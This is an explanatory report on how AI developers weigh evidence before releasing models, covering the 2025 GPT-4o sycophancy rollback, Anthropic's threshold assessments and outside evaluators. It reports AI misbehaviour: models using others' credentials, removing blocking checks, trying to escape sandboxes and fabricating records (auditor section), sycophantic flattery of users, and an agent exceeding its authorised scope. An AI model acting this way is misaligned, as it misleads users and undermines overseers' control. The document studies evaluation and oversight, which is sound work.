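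Monitoring a model can reveal faults that nobody wrote a test for. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause the training. It also monitors models used inside the company. But its researchers' work differs from what customers do and changes over time, so a new model might cause fewer incidents than the old one just because staff gave it easier tasks. To make comparisons fairer, OpenAI uses the deployment simulation described earlier.

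The AI auditors look for failures that are too rare to show up in ordinary use, or too serious to wait for. OpenAI gives them considerable computing power, and they can change the task or its environment after seeing how the model responds. They have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. Some models tried to get outside a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to recover lost data, and some fabricated replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI also uses the auditors' findings to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain such behaviour. As RBC-Ukraine notes, the results depend on the auditors' access and resources, and don't show how often a fault occurs in real use.

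The three sources could work together to assess whether a model fabricates records, and how often. Suppose an auditor finds that a model can be led to invent a missing record. OpenAI could build a fixed test from the finding and check whether the next model invents records less often under the same conditions. Monitoring would then give some idea of how often this happens in real work, provided the monitors can recognise an invented record. If they can't, a low count would not be a reason to ignore the auditor's finding.

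OpenAI says it weighs these results alongside controlled experiments when deciding on training and release, and plans to make the auditors' work a core source of evidence for its safety cases. It gives no formula for combining the results and no rule for what to do when they conflict. The scheme isn't designed to establish whether a model is useful, so a company launching a product would still need trials with people.

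Outsiders have begun to examine part of the scheme. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week pilot in which staff from the AI research organisation will work at OpenAI's offices. They will assess how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and report to OpenAI and the public.

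## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, when the methods disagreed

In April 2025, OpenAI's managers had to decide which evidence to trust about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Results from the fixed tests and a live trial looked good, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, and three days later began withdrawing it because it flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to seek approval at the expense of honest or useful answers.

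### The review and the launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, describes how staff tested each candidate model. They ran fixed tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, as well as safety tests that could block a launch. People who design the model's behaviour also spent time talking to it, which staff called a "vibe check". If a candidate passed the safety checks, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how much they used the model.

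Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update, and the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores went into the A/B test. Users preferred the replies from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back every day when using it. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off.

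The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers explained the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees also recalled a Slack channel the team had opened to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. In that case, the managers made their decision after hearing a vaguer warning than the testers could have given them.

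OpenAI's managers considered whether to hold back the update because of a few subjective impressions, despite its good results, and decided to launch because the trial users had liked it. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this was the biggest mistake. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2025) objects that the company overrode the vibe checks because of automated tests and A/B results.

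The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how the model uncritically praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

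The rollback didn't end the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, one of the recent updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged were too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A developer that relies on rolling back bad updates needs to know that the previous version is sound.

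### Why the good results were weak evidence

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Capability benchmarks can miss sycophancy because a model that flatters its users can still solve equations. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of its release process. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

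The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for harm caused by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch the model praising an ordinary user's bad business plan. OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, so it may not have red teamed a personality update.

The A/B test did reach ordinary users, but it measured whether they liked the model, and the update's training had already rewarded replies likely to win that kind of approval, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Choosing the best-liked of several versions probably made the sycophancy worse, because more flattering versions had an advantage.

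The AI researcher John Schulman, quoted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes a message and rates the reply. That was true of both the training votes and the trial. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The expert testers were better placed to notice the flattery because they knew how ChatGPT was supposed to sound and had no business plan of their own at stake. But they couldn't tell from their own conversations how often the model would flatter people or how much harm that would do.

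### The decision in numbers

Suppose that one in ten updates of this kind has a serious fault, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 9 (all numbers here are invented). The good offline results have a likelihood ratio of about 1, because a flattering model would do as well on those tests as a sound one. The A/B result also gets a ratio of 1, though the true ratio may be slightly higher, because if users like flattery, a faulty model could be more likely to win the trial.

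Suppose also that the testers report unease before 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. Their unease then multiplies the odds by 4:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1 \times 1 \times 4 \approx 0.44$$

Odds of 0.44 correspond to a probability of 31%, so the update is still more likely to be sound than faulty. Whether to launch it depends on what each mistake would cost. If p is the probability of a fault and a bad launch costs C times as much as a needless delay, launching has the lower expected cost only when

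$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{1}{C}$$

If launching a bad update is five times as harmful as delaying a good one, the managers should launch only when the odds that the update is bad are below 0.2. At odds of 0.44, it should wait. If the testers had raised no concerns and the managers had left the odds at 0.11, they should have launched under the same rule.

If the testers were harder to please and reported unease before 40% of sound updates instead of 15%, their unease would multiply the odds by only 1.5, to 0.17, and launching would be the right decision. The managers therefore need to know how often the same people complain about updates that turn out well, which isn't in OpenAI's account.

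The cost ratio is just as uncertain. OpenAI could undo a launch in about a day, which limits the damage, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. They don't attribute these cases to HH, which was live for only a few days, but the cases are a good reason to give the harm from a sycophantic model a high weight.

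### Why unease shouldn't be a veto

Lambert has more sympathy for the managers. He writes that many models feel odd and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. Testers may talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. His example is Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which many programmers considered worse than its predecessor because it behaved strangely, though the faults were minor. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and engineers naturally trust what they can measure. He also acknowledges that a long list of measurements can look more complete than it is.

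Giving every tester a veto would stop many good updates. If each of ten testers has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a good update, at least one will object 65% of the time. Testers might also hesitate to mention small doubts if they knew that a single complaint would stop a launch.

Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. OpenAI published a detailed account of this update because it went badly. Companies seldom write about updates that they launched despite similar complaints and didn't have to withdraw. Lambert wonders whether HH was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. The managers couldn't have known this from the word "off", but they could have spent a few more days finding out what the testers had noticed.

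### Turning unease into evidence

The quickest way to find out is to write a short test based on the conversations that bothered the testers. *FIGS* (2026), a careful benchmark for sycophancy, has 390 scenarios designed to elicit flattery over several turns, and another 110 that check whether overcorrection has made the model's responses cold.

In *FIGS*, an automated judge reads each conversation and finds the strongest sentence in which the model takes the user's side, for example by giving her credit she wants or blaming someone else. The fault is mild if deleting that sentence would leave the model's recommendation the same, and more serious if it would change the message the user takes away. The worst reply determines the score, so a model can't make up for flattery by adding a caveat later.

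The choice of scenarios also affects how much sycophancy a test finds. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares recent models and finds more sycophancy in conversations about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. A test that used only office disputes could therefore miss much of the problem. This matters for the 2025 update because, as OpenAI acknowledges, people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which hadn't been a primary focus of its work.

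In the invented example, the managers could use a targeted test to decide whether to launch. Suppose the test catches 90% of faulty updates and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If the update passes, the odds of a fault fall from 0.44 to 0.05, and the managers can launch. If it fails, the odds rise to 4, a probability of 80%, and the update has to wait. The update would pass about two times in three, so in most cases the testers' warning would delay the launch only by the few days needed to write and run the test.

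A blind comparison would show whether the testers can detect a real difference. Staff could give ten testers unlabelled pairs of replies from the old and new models and ask each tester which model flatters more. If the testers were guessing, nine or more would pick the new model only about 1% of the time. Staff should also occasionally present the existing model as a new one, to learn how often testers feel uneasy when nothing has changed.

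Testers could also record specific predictions before each launch. The retailer's returns manager, who thinks the assistant is too quick to say yes, might predict a 40% chance that the new version will approve more refunds outside the policy than the old one did. After 20 or 30 such predictions, her managers would have some idea of how much weight to give the next one. If testers predicted only whether each update would be good or bad overall, a useful record would take many years to build, since OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

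### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when the evidence is indirect or qualitative and A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. But it didn't specify how strong a qualitative signal must be to block a launch, or who decides. System cards can't show whether a tester's warning has ever stopped a launch, because they accompany released models.

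That August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the most recent GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on a fixed test, where lower is better, compared with 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. It was 69% less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These figures were preliminary, but they show that a live trial can detect sycophancy if somebody examines the replies instead of only counting users' votes.

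OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score could detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong post about the release, welcomes the immediate improvement but warns that training against flattery could eventually make it subtler and more dangerous. Tests by outsiders are a useful check because outsiders define and score flattery in their own way. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, the later GPT 5.4 ranked in the middle of the models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic.

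Reporting has since become less consistent. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) nor its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a sycophancy result, although both models were for everyday chat. Both cards include tests of emotional reliance in simulated conversations, a subject OpenAI had created tests for in October 2025. But these tests can miss sycophancy, because a model can praise a terrible business plan without encouraging anyone to depend on it. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately, but readers can't tell from these cards whether the improvement has lasted.

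The methods disagreed again in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the test may exaggerate the problem. Staff saw no increase in undesirable replies during the live trial, so OpenAI launched the model and promised to keep monitoring it and investigate the discrepancy. OpenAI used the trial better than it had in 2025, because staff were looking for the fault itself.

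But the trial may have been too small to detect the change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 20 in 100,000 replies from the July version would break the company's rules on mental health. If staff checked 50,000 replies in a trial, they would expect about 10 violations at that rate, and 15 if violations became 50% more common. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Unless the trial was much larger than this, the simulated conversations should have carried more weight.

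## How developers and product teams decide on release

Shortly before a GPT-4o launch, OpenAI's managers had to weigh a vague warning against good test results. For the most serious risks, developers try to decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and check whether each new model has reached one. As models become too capable for the tests, these checks depend increasingly on human judgement.

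### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes one such decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company planned to release Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections and had to decide whether the model had crossed either of two thresholds that would require stronger ones. One concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other was the ability to do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic worries that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress until its ways of assessing risk no longer work.

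Staff tested several versions of the model from different points in its training. Some had no safety training, because testers can't measure a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Different versions did best in different subjects, so staff counted the highest score any version achieved. Any error this causes is likely to be on the cautious side.

Specialist teams summarised the findings in a report, which a separate team called Alignment Stress Testing reviewed and criticised. The report and the criticism went to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who made the final decision. Naming the people who decide makes it clear who is responsible for a mistake. But the decision-makers, testers and internal reviewers all work for the company that wants to sell the model.

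A model that crosses a threshold can still be released if its safeguards are good enough, so Anthropic tests those too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the safeguards in ASL-3. Filters check conversations as they happen, and the company pays outsiders who find ways past them. Staff look for universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work on many forbidden requests. They also vet customers who want an exemption from the filters and protect the model's weights from theft.

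### What could clear Opus 4.6 on biology

Anthropic had several kinds of evidence about whether the model could help with biological weapons, and they pointed in different directions:

| Test | Result with Opus 4.6 | Result that would raise concern |
|---|---|---|
| Six short computational biology tasks | Passed the lower limit on all six, a first for a Claude model | Passing the lower limit |
| Virology protocol trial | 6.6 critical errors out of 18, on average | Fewer than 1.8 |
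| Creative biology trial | About twice the control group's score, but no plan that experts broadly thought likely to succeed | A significant difference, with some participants fully succeeding |
| Red teaming by over a dozen experts | Made research faster, but did not consistently produce new ideas | No numerical limit |

Opus 4.6 passed the computational tasks, so Anthropic had to rely on slower trials with people. If the model had failed, the company could have ruled out the danger without them. Anthropic explains this reasoning for another automated test, a set of questions about unusual biology. A model that does badly on them probably can't help anyone design a weapon, but nobody knows what score would show that it can. Opus 4.6 scored 60%, while biology PhDs who tried some of the questions scored 14%.

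In the virology trial, experts with PhDs had to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. An early group using Opus 4 had two days and made 8.4 critical errors. A later group using Opus 4.5 had four days and made 5.6, and a third group using Opus 4.6 had three days and made 6.6. The groups with more time made fewer errors, as one would expect even if all three models were equally helpful. The higher error count with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5 is therefore weak evidence that the newer model was less dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that the time limits may explain some of the differences. The trial is better evidence that none of the groups came close to a workable protocol.

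Anthropic had originally treated fewer than 4.5 critical errors in this trial as an important warning, but lowered the limit to 1.8 after further analysis and expert advice. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose result was well above both limits. It could matter for a later model whose users make three critical errors, which would have raised concern under the old limit but not under the new one.

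Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the weapons threshold, but admitted that the case was less clear than it would like. This is partly because the company has limited information about who might try to build such weapons and what help they would need, and more testing of the model can't fill that gap.

### Asking sixteen members of staff

The threshold for automating AI research was harder to judge. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability that the company could no longer use them to rule it out. In one test, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster with an experimental harness, more than double its result with the usual one. The limit set for that test was a 300-fold speed-up, which Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work.

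Even a test that the model narrowly failed offered little reassurance. To test for a lower checkpoint, Anthropic used 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would probably take a software engineer more than an hour. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of them on average, just short of the half needed to pass. OpenAI's audit found many faulty tasks in this benchmark, so a few of the 45 may have been impossible. If three were, the model solved 50.6% of the rest, which was enough to pass. The result had no practical consequence, because Anthropic had already met the requirements attached to that checkpoint.

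The company based its decision on the higher threshold mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with three months of improvements to its tools and harness, had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Several of the five who said yes had given other answers inconsistent with that, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. When Anthropic contacted all five, each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

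Asking the five who said yes what they meant was reasonable, but asking only them could only lower the count. Suppose four of the 16 would say yes after careful thought, but a quarter of people misread the question and give the opposite answer. Three of the four then say yes, and so do three of the other twelve. Following up on those six answers removes the three mistakes but misses the fourth person who meant yes, so the final count is three instead of four. Employees may also change a yes to a no if they see that their company questions only yes answers.

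The sample was also small. If the 16 were a random selection of technical staff, five yes answers would be consistent with 11% to 59% of all technical staff agreeing, and zero would be consistent with up to 21%. Anthropic hadn't decided beforehand how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold, although it expected a model that had crossed it to get many from most parts of the company.

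The choice of staff surveyed also matters. Earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users, but this one included people in infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic explains that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. Next time, Anthropic could survey both groups, report their results separately, and have someone who hasn't seen the first answers interview everyone.

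The staff said the model struggled to manage a week of ordinary, ambiguous work by itself, to revise its plans when it learned something new, and to keep track of a large codebase. These reasons are more useful than the count because Anthropic can check whether the next model still has the same weaknesses. Some of the staff also said the model sometimes finished a week's entry-level work in under a day with a little human help, so the remaining gap may be narrow.

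Anthropic did not rely only on the survey. If a model crossed this threshold, the policy required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks from a model with goals of its own. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but still prepared a sabotage risk report to the same standard. This seems the best response to an uncertain result, since the precaution doesn't depend on whether the 16 respondents understood the survey question.

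thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees that the company was right to release the model under ASL-3 but thinks its process "is breaking down". The system card contains some support for this. Under time pressure, staff had used Opus 4.6 itself to find and fix faults in the software that tested it. Anthropic found no sign that the model had dangerous goals and doesn't think this created a significant risk. But it warns that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, staff may accept changes to the tests that they don't fully understand.

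### Judging a model by its predecessor

When a new model is much like one already on sale, a developer can save time by comparing the two. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) notes that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi accepts this reasoning but complains that the tests of autonomy are still saturated and that the company is "going on vibes".

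Comparing a new model with its predecessor is sound for a single release but can mislead over many. If each of ten models is 3% more capable than the last, each will seem about the same as its predecessor, yet the tenth will be 34% more capable than the model that started the chain. Anthropic gave a similar warning about its creative biology questions in February, saying that gradual change could hide the crossing of a threshold. Developers should therefore also compare each new model with the last one they assessed from scratch.

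In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 drew on both direct evidence and comparison with another model. The company now has separate categories for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons but not new ones, because the model still had several of the weaknesses that kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of CB-2. Opus 5.5 went on sale with the same extra biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

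For AI research, the company no longer asks only whether a model could replace a researcher. It also measures whether AI has doubled the pace of development over a sustained period, and says that it hasn't. That may seem odd, because the median estimate in February's survey was that Opus 4.6 had raised people's productivity by 100%. But doubling people's output doesn't double the pace of a project if they spend much of their time waiting. If AI makes a share s of the work f times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

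$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/f}$$

Suppose a project's time is split evenly between people's work and waiting for training runs. Making the people twice as fast would speed up the project by a factor of only 1.33. Even if their work took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

Measuring the pace of a company's research avoids asking staff to imagine what a model might do in three months. However, the company can only observe a sustained change after using AI for some time, so the measure gives no advance warning about a new model. When METR evaluated Opus 5.5, it considered both whether the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. A release decision depends mainly on the first question, which requires a forecast.

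In assessing alignment risk, Anthropic gave more weight to a series of incidents than to good test results. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Opus 5.5 then got the best results yet on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), but the company kept its estimate at "low". This is sensible, because the earlier incidents had shown that models could do things their developers hadn't expected, and a better score on the company's own scenarios doesn't rule out further unexpected behaviour.

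Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument behind that estimate and is close to a written safety case. It makes separate claims about whether models could hide their abilities, how much harm their known faults could do, and how likely serious unknown faults are. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as a sudden change in models' abilities as they get larger.

Opus 5.5 also shows why developers have to judge a model together with its safeguards. In tests of computer use and programming without the usual extra protections, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and was the most willing to help with legitimate security work. Because of the weaker refusals, Anthropic released it with filters that leave a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks. These filters also block some customers' harmless requests, and the company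 is still working to reduce the number.

### Holding a model back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

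Strong capability doesn't make up for an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions. It probably makes the problem worse, because an agent that is good at getting round obstacles can do more damage. A separate pass mark for staying within instructions would block the release of such an agent, even if an average of its capability and alignment scores might let it through.

The researchers' warning was also easier to act on than the one about GPT-4o. Managers have little to investigate when testers say "It feels off", but engineers can test whether an agent stays within its permissions and repeat the test after a fix. Other developers could learn more from the decision if they knew how often the model had overstepped its permissions and how often OpenAI would have tolerated it. A later version will also need to do more than pass the same tests, because it may recognise them.

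Anthropic announced two decisions on 30 November that some coverage treated as one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes them separately. The company delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new advanced models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company could extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

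Anthropic put off releasing some of its frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company was also moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. The release pause was therefore due to the state of the safeguards, not a bad test result for any particular model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a model's danger depends partly on what safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them.

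The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training and when it will start. The company also decides for itself when its progress is satisfactory. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement and ten days before its shares began trading.

This objection is strong against the training delay but weaker against the pause on releases, because anyone can see whether a new model goes on sale. Outsiders still can't tell what would end the pause. Anthropic could fix this by publishing targets, such as the share of known misuse its systems must detect and the share of harmless conversations they may wrongly flag. Outsiders could then judge whether the company had met those targets before it resumed releases.

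### Outside evaluators

Developers choose which results to publish as well as when to release a model. In his September essay, Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside evaluators can provide a check, but only if they have enough time and access and can say what they find.

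Outside evaluators often have very little time to test a model before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

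Suppose a team has a 5% chance each day of finding a serious fault if the model has one. Its chance of finding the fault is 64% over 20 days, but only 19% over four. If sound models always get a clean report, a clean report cuts the odds of a fault by nearly two thirds after 20 days, but by less than a fifth after four. The public may see the same "no serious problems found" in both cases, so evaluators should state how long they had and what they left out.

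The terms of an outside evaluator's access matter as much as the time it gets. METR evaluated Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, through the same kind of connection a software company would use. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR said it wasn't checking whether the model complied with Anthropic's thresholds or had any particular alignment properties. Anthropic's statement that outside testing agreed with its judgement on AI research therefore supports a narrower claim than "independent experts approved the release".

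Outside evaluators that take no payment from AI companies still face other pressures. METR has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement for outside evaluation would change this. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them.

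Anthropic has tried to go further by giving embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access like that of its own employees. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so it has a commercial reason not to embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment. Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which didn't mention the possible conflict of interest.

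thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes embedded evaluators but says that Anthropic and OpenAI aren't giving them the full access that the companies promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. That is a legitimate concern, but it means that an evaluator's report should list the requests for access that the company refused. An embedded evaluator who asks to see the 16 original survey answers and gets only the final count has learned something that the public should know too.

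Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluations are still among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Their value for a release decision depends on whether poor results can come early enough to change it. A company that has already set a launch date and gives an evaluator four days has little opportunity to act on the findings.

### Teams that build on a model

Managers of ordinary products have less at stake and usually gather different evidence. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, teams in 75% of the case studies used no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Those methods use real customers and real tasks, so teams needn't worry whether their tests resemble the product.

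They also find faults only after customers have run into them. The retailer's benchmark, by contrast, exposed the wrong deadlines for sale items before launch. A product team should probably have at least a small benchmark of its most common and most costly cases, even if it relies on monitoring for the rest.

How much evidence the team needs before launch depends on whether it can undo a mistake. If the assistant gives a wrong delivery date, staff can correct it. If it pays a fraudulent refund, the retailer loses up to $100. But if it gives a woman's address to a violent former partner, switching the assistant off the next day won't help her. The retailer could reasonably let the assistant answer delivery questions after running a benchmark and reviewing a few days of transcripts. It shouldn't give the assistant access to addresses until engineers have restricted what it can retrieve and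 red teamers have tried hard to get round the restriction.

In a staged release, the team launches to a small share of users and expands if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the retailer has 20,000 conversations a week, the assistant mishandles one in 1,000, and staff notice half of the mistakes. If the assistant handles 1% of the conversations for a week, staff have a 10% chance of noticing a mistake. If it handles 10%, they have a 63% chance. A week at 1% in which staff notice no mistakes is therefore almost no evidence that the assistant is ready for everyone.

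The staff need about 6,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of noticing the fault, which will affect about six customers in that number of conversations. Both figures are the same whether the retailer collects the conversations over three weeks at 10% of traffic or in just over two days at full traffic. A slower release reduces the harm when mistakes take time to discover. If complaints arrive two weeks late, the assistant will mishandle another 40 conversations at full traffic before anyone knows, but only four at 10%.

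Evidence too weak to support a full launch can still justify a staged release. Suppose the odds of this fault are 0.1 after testing, and launching a faulty assistant to everyone would be 50 times as bad as a needless delay. By the rule used for GPT-4o, the managers should launch to everyone only if the odds are below 0.02. If launching a faulty assistant to 10% of users would be only five times as bad as a delay, the odds need only be below 0.2, so they can go ahead with that stage. After 6,000 conversations without a sign of the fault, the odds fall to 0.005 and the managers can launch to everyone. They should agree beforehand on who can halt the expansion and what would make them do so.

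Staged release works much less well for the risks that frontier developers fear most. An early group of vetted customers may contain nobody who wants to build a weapon, so a month without incidents among them is weak evidence about what attackers would do. Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove dangerous instructions it has already given someone, and a developer can't take back weights it has published.

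Frontier developers usually release a model inside the company first. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 to its own staff before selling it, and they used it heavily to write code and generate data. That gave the company evidence from real work, but a model with access to a developer's systems could also sabotage research or weaken security before any customer had used it. The August Risk Report therefore describes a review before internal deployment.

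Anthropic is now also trying out a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research to make future models more capable, though safety work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for such research. Fourteen days include ten working days, half the time AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs. The longer wait would leave time for a full evaluation and some time to act on it.
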